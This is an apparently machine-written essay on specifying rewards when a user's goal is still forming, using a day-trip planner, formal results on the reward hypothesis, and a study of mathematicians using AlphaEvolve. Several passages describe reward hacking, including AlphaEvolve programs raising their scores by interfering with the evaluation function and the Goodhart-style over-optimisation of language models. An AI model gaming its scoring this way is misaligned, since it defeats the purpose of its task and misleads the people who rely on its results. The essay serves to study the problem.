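# Specifying a reward when the user's goal is still forming

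## Fixed objectives and goals that form during the work

An AI system that works towards a goal needs an *objective*, which states what counts as success in a form the system can optimise. Optimising means searching the available actions or results for the ones that score best. A person can write the objective, or the system can estimate it from what the person says and does. Most methods of either kind assume that the person has a goal before the work starts and keeps it until the end. But in design, writing, research and much everyday planning, people often start with a rough idea and work out what they want by making something and looking at it. Until they have worked it out, it is unclear what the system should optimise.

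In reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error, the objective takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. The system tries to make the total as large as possible. Over a sequence of *n* steps the total is

*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

where *r*₁ is the reward for the first step, *r*₂ the reward for the second, and so on. A chess program might get 0 for every move along the way and 1 for a win. Economists work with a close relative, the *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Engineers choose a reward function for a machine, whereas a utility function usually describes a person. The two meet when engineers estimate somebody's utility function and then have a system maximise the estimate.

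Reward functions are easy to get wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but writes the objective as something like "minimise visible clutter". The robot can score well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose is called *reward hacking*.

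Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward function, which the system optimises, with the true reward function, which scores what the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Almost no proxy meets this condition. If the system may choose any behaviour, including randomised behaviour, two genuinely different reward functions can meet it only when one of them is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same score.

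The definition requires a true reward function that the proxy can differ from. This requirement seems harmless for the robot, whose owner recognizes a tidy house on sight, but it is more of a problem when the owner hasn't yet worked out what they want.

### A day trip from 100 sights

*Toward AI assistants that let designers design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2023) gives a small example of this, which dates back to the paper's 2021 preprint. Someone is planning a day trip of at most 12 hours and has 100 possible sights to choose from. The task suits a computer because there are about 186 billion ways to pick eight sights out of 100, even ignoring their order. To let a computer help, De Peuter and colleagues encode the goal as a utility function that combines the trip's cost with how enjoyable it is.

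The enjoyment part of the objective is hard to specify. The planners have to answer questions like "How many museums are we willing to visit in a day?", and most people have no figure ready. They find out that five is too many when they look at a draft with five museums in it. De Peuter and colleagues describe such goals as tacit at first and made concrete through trial and error. Their assistant tries to infer the goal from what the user does, though a more obvious approach is to ask the user.

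### The same question in four situations

Suppose the assistant asks the user, before drafting anything, for the most museums they would accept. How useful this question is depends on whether the user's goal is already fixed or still forming.

The user may simply have left something out, in which case her goal was *unstated*. She has known for years that she gets tired after two museums, but she didn't think to mention it. When the assistant asks, she answers "two", and it discards every itinerary with three or more. Much of the research on clarifying questions addresses this case. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), for instance, studies how much omitted intent a system can recover, given how much the user left out and how much interaction the user will tolerate. It builds on *elicitation*, which means learning a person's goal by asking questions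 or having them compare options. Formal versions of elicitation assign each question a penalty, which is outweighed if the answer improves later decisions enough.

Another user has never spent a whole day sightseeing. Asked how many museums he wants to visit, he says "five, maybe?" because he likes museums, and the assistant drafts a day with five. When he reads that the third visit is at two in the afternoon, he realises he would want to be outdoors by then. His tastes did not change as he read. His goal was *undiscovered*, meaning that his limit was already two museums but he didn't know it yet. Almost any full draft would have shown him this. His answer of five was a guess, and a guess can be worse than no answer if the assistant treats it as a rule.

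Another user has a free Saturday and doesn't know what sort of day she wants. She says that the number depends, and she is right. The first draft puts a museum in a converted power station next to a 1930s swimming pool. She likes the pair, asks for more buildings of that kind, and ends up with an architecture walk through five museums. If the draft had opened with a boat trip, she might have spent the day on the river, seen no museums, and been just as pleased. Her goal was *unformed*, meaning that what she wanted was settled only during the work. The question fails here because there is not yet a right number for her to give.

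A goal can also change after it forms. Suppose the assistant asks for a limit, and the user says "two" and means it. The assistant plans around two, but while checking opening hours the user reads about the town's history, gets interested, and now wants four. The philosopher Michael Bratman held that a settled intention lasts until the person carries it out or reconsiders it, and this user has reconsidered. An assistant that keeps enforcing the limit of two wrongly assumes *stationary preferences*, preferences that stay the same throughout the interaction. De Peuter and colleagues point out that elicitation methods generally make that assumption.

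Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems in *How Systems Treat Intent* and reached a similar view of clarifying questions. They found that the same follow-up question serves a different purpose depending on what the user already has in mind. They distinguish cases where the user has an answer but has not conveyed it from cases where no answer exists yet. They also set apart details for which any reasonable choice will do, such as whether lunch is at 12:30 or 1:00, and asking about those mostly wastes the user's time.

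The "no answer yet" category covers both goals the user hasn't discovered and goals the user hasn't formed. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a method for training assistants to help users find out what they want, separates the two. It models only discovery, in which the assistant can only bring up possibilities the user already leans towards, and leaves out users who construct a goal from nothing during the conversation. It also assumes that a discovered intent stays discovered, which excludes changes of mind.

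Real cases can be hard to sort. In an example that Ram and colleagues take from one of the systems they reviewed, a parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and still be unable to list the criteria, though showing the system some pictures might convey them. By contrast, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an invented case in which a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, gets a written risk analysis, and replies that this was not what was needed, but can't say what was. Over two more exchanges the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. The paper treats the manager's failure to answer a direct question as evidence that the meaning was not yet determinate when the request went out. That conclusion seems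 too quick, because if the meeting was already in the diary, the manager's needs may have made a summary the right thing from the start, without the manager noticing. Failing to answer rules out a goal that is merely unstated and easy to put into words, but it doesn't show whether the goal was undiscovered or not yet formed.

Current systems often fail well before this point. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how research agents, systems that search for material and write up an answer, handle requests with key information missing. Every agent in the study most often answered without any sign of having noticed the gap. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and continued, and seldom asked the user. The paper acknowledges that the unnoticed gaps may have been mild enough to fill with a sensible guess, but answer quality fell for a large share of the underspecified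 requests.

The interactive systems in Ram and colleagues' review look better in this respect because many of them handle details that the user has left open or not yet decided. But the reviewers conclude that designers usually build systems to work out how to express an intended outcome, and rarely to check whether the user has formed one. Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, so an assistant like them would treat "five, maybe?" and "two, I mean it" as the same sort of instruction.

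### Ill-defined problems

Planners faced this problem long before anyone tried to build an assistant. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called the problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as a chess problem or an equation. Someone who has to find mate in three moves knows what the task is and can check the answer. With poverty, each way of stating the problem already suggests how to solve it. If the problem is low wages, the remedy lies in the economy; if it is missing skills, the remedy lies in schools. Planners therefore cannot finish stating the problem before they start solving it. They also have no rule for when to stop, so they stop when the money or time runs out, or when they decide the result is good enough.

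A problem is *ill-defined* when nobody can write down, before starting, the test that a solution has to pass. The day trip is mildly ill-defined. Deciding that the day is about architecture both advances the plan and restates its purpose, and nothing marks a draft as final. But the trip lacks some features of what Rittel and Webber called wicked problems. They held that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because a city cannot build a motorway as a trial and then remove it without consequences. A draft itinerary can simply be discarded. An early mistake about the goal matters much more when the work resembles building the motorway than when it resembles drafting the itinerary.

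### What an optimiser does with an early answer

Optimising for a user's first ratings can produce a worse plan than not optimising at all, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each visit takes an hour and a half, so a 12-hour day holds eight, ignoring travel. Before seeing any draft, the user rates a museum at 8 points of enjoyment and a park at 5. An optimiser given those ratings schedules eight museums, for 64 points. When the user sees the plan, they realise that each museum after the third is worth only about 1 point, which lowers the plan's score to about 29. A planner that simply mixed four museums with four parks, without optimising, would have scored 52 by the original ratings and about 45 by the revised ones.

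The stronger optimiser did worse because it was stronger. The user's rating was accurate for the kind of day they had pictured, with a museum or two in it. The optimiser scheduled as much of the highest-rated activity as the day allowed, which was an amount the user had never thought about, and the user then revised the rating. An optimiser given an early statement of a goal tends to work hardest on the part that the user is most likely to revise.

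Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a similar pattern in the training of language models and link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early in training, answers improve as scores rise. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards outputs unlike those from which the evaluator learned, and the score stops tracking quality. They assume that a true objective exists, so their account fits an undiscovered goal better than an unformed one. When the goal is unformed, there is no true objective for the score to diverge from, and the risk is that the system puts its effort into one direction before the user has had a chance to want another.

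The eight-museum draft still had some value, because seeing it taught the user that three museums was the limit. A cautious plan might have hidden that. If drafts take little effort and the assistant treats the objective behind them as provisional, over-optimising an early statement may be a good way to find out what is wrong with it. It is a bad way if the assistant has already acted on the draft, for example by buying tickets.

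Researchers have drawn five different conclusions about what an assistant should do. It could work from a written objective that people revise when it fails, infer a hidden goal from the user's behaviour, or help the user discover what they want. Some argue that it should accept that the goal is created during the work, and others that it should search without a target, or at least keep the user's options open. Much of the disagreement depends on whether users discover their goals or create them, and studies of designers at work provide some evidence on this question. When a goal changes during the work, it is not obvious whether success should be measured against the original goal or the final one, and somebody has to decide which counts if the assistant's own suggestions can change what the user wants.

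## Write the objective down and revise it when it fails

The simplest of these answers is to keep the written objective. The user or an engineer writes down the best version they have, the system optimises it, and when the result is wrong they correct the objective and run the system again. In the day-trip example, the user reads the eight-museum plan, lowers the rating for every museum after the third, and asks for another draft. Nobody has to know the whole goal in advance, but revision can only succeed if some objective would express the goal once the user has worked it out.

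### Can a reward function express any goal?

The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be described as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. The expected total is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a day on the coast is worth 60 in sun and 20 in rain, and the two are equally likely, its expected total is 40.

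Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the bolder claim in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. A robot whose reward depends on a clean kitchen has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, and might eventually have to persuade children to make less mess. This claim about where abilities come from doesn't settle whether every goal has a reward function. More relevant to a forming goal is their passing remark that a person can supply the reward, for instance with a thumbs-up or a survey answer, and that this can handle goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. The day-tripper would then only need to react to each draft, without stating a rule about museums. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply, objected to the reliance on a single number and turned to vector rewards,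 which keep several scores separate.

The hypothesis also has provable limits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov reward functions cannot express some tasks. These are the standard kind of reward function, in which the reward depends only on the current situation and action. They described a task as a set of acceptable ways to behave. Roughly, a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable behaviour earns a higher total reward than every unacceptable one.

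The day trip can be made into a small case of the same form as one of theirs. A traveller can spend the morning indoors or outdoors, and the afternoon likewise. She wants one of each and doesn't mind the order. Let the reward be *a* for an indoor morning, *b* for an outdoor morning, *c* for an indoor afternoon and *d* for an outdoor afternoon. The two good days earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two bad days earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. But

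(*a* + *d*) + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)

so the good days together earn exactly as much as the bad days together. Whatever four numbers the designer picks, at least one bad day does as well as one of the good days.

A designer can fix this by letting the afternoon's reward depend on how the traveller spent the morning. A reward of 1 for an afternoon that differs from the morning then expresses the task. Expanding the description of the situation this way gets around many such results, but the description can grow very large if the reward depends on everything that has happened so far. The designer could also include the user's state of mind, but the assistant might then get more reward by changing the user's mind.

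Inexpressible tasks also occur outside puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward function. The share of such tasks grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) added three classes of task that contain inexpressible cases: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. To use it, the designer has to say which behaviours are acceptable, which a user with an unformed goal can't yet do.

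### The conditions for a reward function

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start from a person's preferences over *histories*, meaning records of everything that an agent observes and does, and allow for chance by comparing lotteries over histories. A Markov reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

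- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into both options, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor, γ, that depends only on that experience.

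The value *u* of an experience *t* followed by a history *h* is then

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for *t*, and *γ*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest counts. The traveller who wants one half-day indoors breaks the last condition. After an indoor morning she prefers an outdoor afternoon, and after an outdoor morning she prefers the reverse. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but can't turn it round.

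Completeness is the condition that matters most for a goal that is still forming. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether anyone can compare virtues such as justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, if the reward hypothesis is true, a reward can encode only goals whose options can all be compared and whose values share a common scale.

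When she started, the user who ended up on an architecture walk had no ranking of that walk against a day on the river. She wasn't indifferent either, since a free coffee with one of them would have settled the choice for an indifferent person but not for her. Her preferences were incomplete, so no reward function could represent them. By the afternoon she may have satisfied all five conditions. The theorem applies to a set of preferences at one time and doesn't describe how those preferences change. Abel and Ho (2026), who review both formal results in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, remark that researchers typically take goals as fixed.

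### A series of objectives

A defender of written objectives can accept all of this and reply that a forming goal needs a series of objectives, each better than the last. No single objective has to capture the goal, and an early one is useful if the result shows what is wrong with it. First drafts are usually wrong even when the goal is fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true reward is too complex to write out exactly, so the system always optimises an approximation.

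*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty objectives into three groups. The weights may be wrong, as when the objective for the day trip gives every museum 8 points however many come before it. The objective may measure the wrong thing, such as the number of museums when the user cares about learning the town's history. Or it may cover too little, for example by counting enjoyment until five o'clock and ignoring an exhausted evening. In all three cases, there is already a true reward that the written one fails to match. Revising the objective is different when a user moves from museums to architecture, because the user has changed what the trip is for.

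Engineers revise rewards all the time. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers who train driving systems described by correspondence how they had designed the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had written a formula and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the system drove acceptably. The paper identified no research on the consequences of this practice. Serena Booth and colleagues have since examined it, and the title of their 2023 paper, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites, warns of overfitting and invalid task specifications. Overfitting is a natural worry because a designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm succeeds may have fitted it to the algorithm and not to the task.

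Some evidence suggests that a flawed written objective is still worth keeping. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) introduced a method that starts with a person's written reward and corrects it using their comparisons of example behaviour. On benchmarks built to bring out reward hacking, it did substantially better than learning a reward from comparisons alone. Like Wang and colleagues' account of over-optimisation, the method assumes that a true reward function exists, so it is better suited to a goal that hasn't been discovered yet than to one that is still forming.

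Some systems also automate the revision. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, in which a user gives a broad goal, such as a potent, safe antibiotic that chemists can make. One component turns the goal into measurable objectives, and another writes code to score candidates against them. A third searches for candidates with high scores, and a fourth examines the results so that the next round can use different objectives. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives such systems a common notation. An inner loop searches for the design *x* with the highest score Ψ(*x*, *λ*), where *λ* is the current criterion. An outer loop checks that design against an external evaluation Φ and revises *λ*.

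The phrase "each better than the last" depends on Φ. In the antibiotic search, a laboratory test can show whether a compound kills bacteria, and the test doesn't change when the objective does. On a day trip, the only external evaluation is the user's own judgement, which is still forming. If she would have been just as pleased with a day on the river, the architecture objective is no improvement on the river objective. The defender can instead make the weaker claim that each new objective addresses a complaint about the last result. For that, the user only needs to see that the result is wrong and say something about why.

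### Eleven mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of people working in this way. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe who used AlphaEvolve for three months. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program, and the versions that score well become the starting points for further rewriting. The participants chose their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Some rarely wrote code. Together they created more than 2,300 experiments, and several of them have published papers on their findings.

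Each participant had a 45-minute introduction and, after three or four weeks, an interview of up to an hour. Bäuerle and colleagues also collected the messages in a channel participants shared with the development team, and logs of every experiment's set-up and results. Two researchers independently labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then compared labels and settled their differences.

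A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function. For example, the kissing-number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The problem statement describes this in ordinary language. The initial program is a simple, poor solution, perhaps one that places a few spheres. The evaluation function is code that checks each candidate and returns its scores, and AlphaEvolve cannot alter it. This function is the objective because AlphaEvolve searches for candidates that score well on it.

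Bäuerle and colleagues spent nine months developing the interface with in-house experts. The experts found that a mathematically sound request could still be poorly suited to the search. For the kissing-number problem, asking for the best arrangement of spheres worked less well than asking for a program that improves an arrangement within a time limit. The developers built these lessons into an assistant that drafts all three items from a short description.

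A full run takes thousands of calls to language models and can last for days, so the interface lets the user test the draft first. The user runs it in a sealed-off environment, looks at the scores and a picture of the resulting construction, and corrects whatever is wrong. A critique agent, a language model with a list of known tricks, also checks whether a candidate could raise its score without solving the problem.

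Participants relied heavily on the test stage. A few pasted in long, careful descriptions, but most typed something brief and expected to fix it later. One "deliberately didn't spend too long" on deciding what they wanted, because correcting the assistant's guess seemed easier. Most ran more than one experiment per problem, typically starting with short runs that they stopped and changed, then moving on to runs of several days.

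Bäuerle and colleagues call this *intentmaking*, the process of discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by working with an AI system. They contrast it with using a coding assistant, where the user mostly knows what they want and the difficulty is communicating it. The participants alternated between intentmaking and *sensemaking*, or interpreting the results and working out what went wrong.

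### The hyperplane exchange

A conversation between a participant and a member of the development team shows one revision in detail. The task was apparently to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane generalizes a straight line across a square, or a flat plane through a cube, to any number of dimensions. AlphaEvolve easily found solutions with the obvious number of hyperplanes, and with one fewer after a hint, but then stalled.

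The team member diagnosed the reward as too sparse, because an attempt that was nearly good enough scored no better than a hopeless one. The participant asked for partial scores, so that a six-plane solution close to becoming a five-plane one might score 5.1. To define "close", the team member suggested favouring solutions in which five planes do nearly all the cutting over those in which six share it equally. The participant thought the natural measure was the proportion of edges cut, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete attempts while still ranking complete ones first.

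An invented formula shows why the size of the penalty matters. Let the cost of an attempt, which the search tries to make small, be

cost = number of planes + *p* × number of missed edges

A complete solution with six planes scores 6, where lower is better. Suppose an attempt with five planes misses two edges. With a penalty of *p* = 0.1 per missed edge, it scores 5.2, so the search would prefer it even though it doesn't solve the problem. With *p* = 10, it scores 25, which is worse than the complete solution but far better than the 205 for a five-plane attempt that misses 20 edges. The larger penalty still guides the search toward missing fewer edges, without ranking an incomplete attempt above the complete solution.

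Reinforcement learning has a related result for rewards given at each step. Abel and Ho explain it with a runner who is training for a marathon and earns a bonus for every improvement on the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for slower days, the best strategy is to slow down and speed up repeatedly. To leave the best behaviour unchanged, the bonuses have to be based on a number assigned to each situation, so that, ignoring discounting, the runner loses by moving back what they gained by moving forward. AlphaEvolve scores finished programs rather than steps, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly, but in both cases rewarding partial progress can change which behaviour or program scores best.

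The high penalty ranks attempts correctly, but it doesn't remove the participant's worry, because improving a 99% solution may never lead to a complete one. Bäuerle and colleagues use the exchange as an illustration and don't say how the revised run turned out.

They distinguish *domain experimentation*, which teaches users about their problem, from *instrument experimentation*, which teaches them how the AI system behaves. In this exchange, the early runs showed which solutions were easy to reach, and discussing partial scores brought out what the participant knew about near-complete solutions, which the original score had left out. The participant also learned that the tool stalls when all failures look alike. The final evaluation function would mix both kinds of lesson, and someone reading it later could not easily tell which parts describe the mathematics and which are there to help the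 search. The participant's aim, to cut every edge with fewer planes, stayed the same throughout.

Sparse scores are a common obstacle in research. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) notes that breakthroughs are rare and that long periods can pass without positive feedback. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports failure rates for rewards that two automated methods wrote for 20 robot manipulation tasks. One method's rewards gave no useful learning signal in 21.2% of cases and let the robot score highly while failing the task in 10.4%. The other method's figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. The paper proposes a rival method, which was a reason to look for failures, but for both methods an uninformative reward was at least twice as common as an exploitable one.

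### Reward hacks and lost versions

The AlphaEvolve participants often ran into exploitable scores, despite the critique agent. Candidate programs raised their scores without making mathematical progress, for example by interfering with a quantity that the evaluation function measured. Participants would think a run was going well, then discover that its score came from an exploit. They found out by looking at pictures, the constructions themselves and the shape of the score curve, and rarely by reading the programs, which could exceed a thousand lines. They then closed the loophole and started again.

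Such a revision makes the objective more precise without changing the goal. A mathematician who sees a program tamper with the scoring doesn't have to reconsider what she wants. She already knew that such a result shouldn't count but hadn't thought to exclude it.

Participants also lost track of their revisions. They built up dozens of slightly different experiments and had to open each one to remember what they had changed. One wanted a tree showing how each version came from another, and an easier way to restore old ones. The drafting assistant sometimes made matters worse by damaging other evaluation code when asked to update a single function. This is a serious practical problem if a forming goal needs a series of objectives, because a user who can't say why one objective replaced another can't return to an abandoned idea and may not notice that the series has drifted from what they cared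 about.

### When revision works

The study suggests that revision works when the user can run many trials and recognise a bad result. The participants averaged about 200 experiments each, or more than two a day, and Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they faced no strict limits on computing. Mathematics also suits the method because a program can check many results automatically, and an expert can often see from a picture that something is wrong. A person planning a first garden or a first research project may be unable to run many trials or recognise a bad result.

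The effect of revising the objective is harder to judge, because the study had no comparison group working on the same problems with a fixed objective or a different interface. The published papers show that experts got worthwhile results with AlphaEvolve, but the search itself or the team's advice might account for much of that. In the hyperplane exchange, for example, the team member diagnosed the problem and proposed the penalty. Bäuerle and colleagues were also evaluating an interface they had designed.

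The study also doesn't show many goals forming from nothing. The in-house experts typically began with a clear mathematical objective but were unsure how to pursue it, and the outside participants often knew what answer they were looking for. Their criteria for a good solution developed as they saw results, which also makes success harder to measure, but their goals mostly stayed the same. There are hints that some goals were less fixed. Participants tried ideas they would otherwise have left alone, and some studied a promising program to extract its strategy and use it elsewhere. A mathematician who sets out to improve a number and ends up wanting to understand a strategy has a new goal, but Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

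The method is weakest when runs are expensive. If each run independently has a one-in-three chance of giving a satisfactory result, someone who can afford ten runs has about a 98% chance of at least one success, while someone who can afford only one has a 33% chance. Cheap tests and simulations can narrow the gap by catching errors early. But Bäuerle and colleagues accept that some features of a problem emerge only during a long search, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that simulators can be wrong.

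An irreversible run, like building Rittel and Webber's motorway, is worse because the user can still revise the objective but can't undo what the system has done. The defender can add a penalty for irreversible steps or require a person to approve each one. Both precautions help with losses that somebody foresees. But a user whose goal is still forming may approve a step that rules out something they will later want, because they don't yet have a reason to object.

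## Infer the hidden goal from what the user does

A user who can't write a rule about museums may still delete the third museum from a draft itinerary. Some researchers treat that deletion as evidence of her goal. They assume that she has a utility function and that her choices depend on it, so the assistant can try to infer the function from those choices. This approach still requires someone to list the possible objectives, but not to specify which one is right.

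### From choices to a utility function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives every day trip the same score fits anything a user does, because no choice is then a mistake. The methods therefore need a way to choose between explanations.

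They also need to allow for mistakes. Many assume a *noisily rational user*, who knows her utility function and usually, but not always, picks the better option. In a common version, the probability that she picks option A over option B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

where *u* is her utility function and *β* sets how reliable she is. At *β* = 0 she tosses a coin, and as *β* grows she gets closer to always picking the better option. If *β* is 1 and a museum is worth 1.4 points more to her than a park, she picks the museum about 80% of the time. A single choice is weak evidence, but a run of similar choices can be very strong.

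The assistant can also use this formula to elicit preferences by choosing which options the user compares. It might show her two complete day trips and ask which she prefers, picking the pair it expects to learn the most from. Her answer is easier to interpret than her ordinary behaviour because the assistant knows exactly which options she considered. But each comparison takes effort because she has to imagine two whole days.

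Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to deal with than random ones. If a user never adds the park on the far side of town, she may dislike parks, or she may only be looking at sights near her current route. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot always recover both a person's biases and their reward function from behaviour. The assistant therefore has to make assumptions about how people decide.

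### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* applies this reasoning to the written objective. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as treating the reward someone supplies as evidence about what they really prefer, while allowing for their limited ability to specify it.

This could have prevented the eight-museum plan. The user rated a museum at 8 points and a park at 5 while picturing a day with a museum or two. Suppose the assistant considers two utility functions. In one, every museum is worth 8 points. In the other, the first three are worth 8 each and any later ones are worth 1 each. A user with either function would have given the same ratings, so the assistant treats the two functions as equally likely.

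| Plan | Every museum worth 8 | Only the first three worth 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 museums | 64 | 29 | 46.5 |
| 4 museums, 4 parks | 52 | 45 | 48.5 |
| 3 museums, 5 parks | 49 | 49 | 49 |

An assistant that maximises the average schedules three museums, the user's limit, before she complains. It can do this only because somebody put the second function on the list.

### Assistance games

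Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this ruled out too much, since someone who wants help will often explain or demonstrate things. They proposed a model with two players, now usually known as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. It consists of:

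- the possible states of the world, *s*, and the actions open to the person, *a*ᴴ, and to the assistant, *a*ᴿ;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of possible reward parameters, *θ*, which encode the goal and which only the person sees;
- a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), that both players receive;
- a probability distribution, familiar to both players, from which the game draws the first state and *θ*;
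- a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximise the expected total of these rewards, with each later one discounted:

*R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

The state and the actions can change at every step, but *θ* is drawn once and stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as "static".

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, for 1.02 points. The robot would take this as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, and the robot infers that she has little preference and makes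 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 points on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. However, she can only teach this way if she knows that her preference is slight.

An assistance game gives the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its score depends on the person's actual goal and learning more about that goal can raise the score. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual training of chat assistants, in which people rate individual responses. That training rewards responses that look good straight away, which discourages clarifying questions.

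Uncertainty can also be a reason to defer. Suppose the assistant could buy boat tickets and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants to go. The trip is worth 10 points if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Buying the tickets immediately has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the assistant proposes the trip and she accepts only when she wants it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring to her is better unless the delay or interruption reduces that value by more than 4 points. An assistant that was certain about her wishes would gain nothing by deferring.

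This argument depends on the user being able to judge the proposal. If her answer is right with probability *q*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × *q* − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4

which exceeds 2 only when *q* is above 0.6. Below that, the assistant would score better by acting on its own estimate. A user who hasn't settled what sort of day she wants may have no right answer to give, and the calculation then has no value of *q* to use.

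### The day-trip assistant, step by step

*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* applies this kind of inference to the day trip. De Peuter and Kaski's related paper details one version, in which each possible itinerary is a state and adding or removing a sight is an action. The designer, the person planning the trip, starts with an empty itinerary.

The utility function multiplies an enjoyment score by a cost score. Each sight belongs to some of 20 topics, and the designer likes only some topics. An hour at a sight with two topics, one of which she likes, counts as 30 enjoyable minutes. The enjoyment score is the total of these minutes divided by the 720 minutes in the day. The cost score falls from 1 towards 0 as the total admission price passes what she is willing to pay.

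The assistant also needs a model of how the designer reasons. In this model, she looks a few changes ahead and picks a change using a noisy choice rule like the one above. She then compares it with the assistant's suggestion, and the better the suggestion looks, the more likely she is to switch. Some designers also have an *anchoring bias*, a reluctance to move far from what they already have, so they won't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from the current route.

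The assistant holds about a thousand weighted guesses about the designer, each with a complete set of interests, a cost limit and either a bias or none. When she makes a change, the assistant works out how probable that change was under each guess and multiplies the guess's weight by that probability. If she turns down a gallery next to her route, guesses in which she likes art lose weight. If the gallery is two kilometres away, much of the weight moves to guesses in which she is anchored, and the assistant remains unsure whether she likes art.

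The assistant then makes one recommendation, such as "have you considered adding this?". It picks the recommendation with the highest expected value across its weighted guesses about the user's goal, and that value includes what the assistant would learn from her response. She accepts the recommendation or does something else, and the assistant updates its belief and recommends again.

### Results with simulated designers

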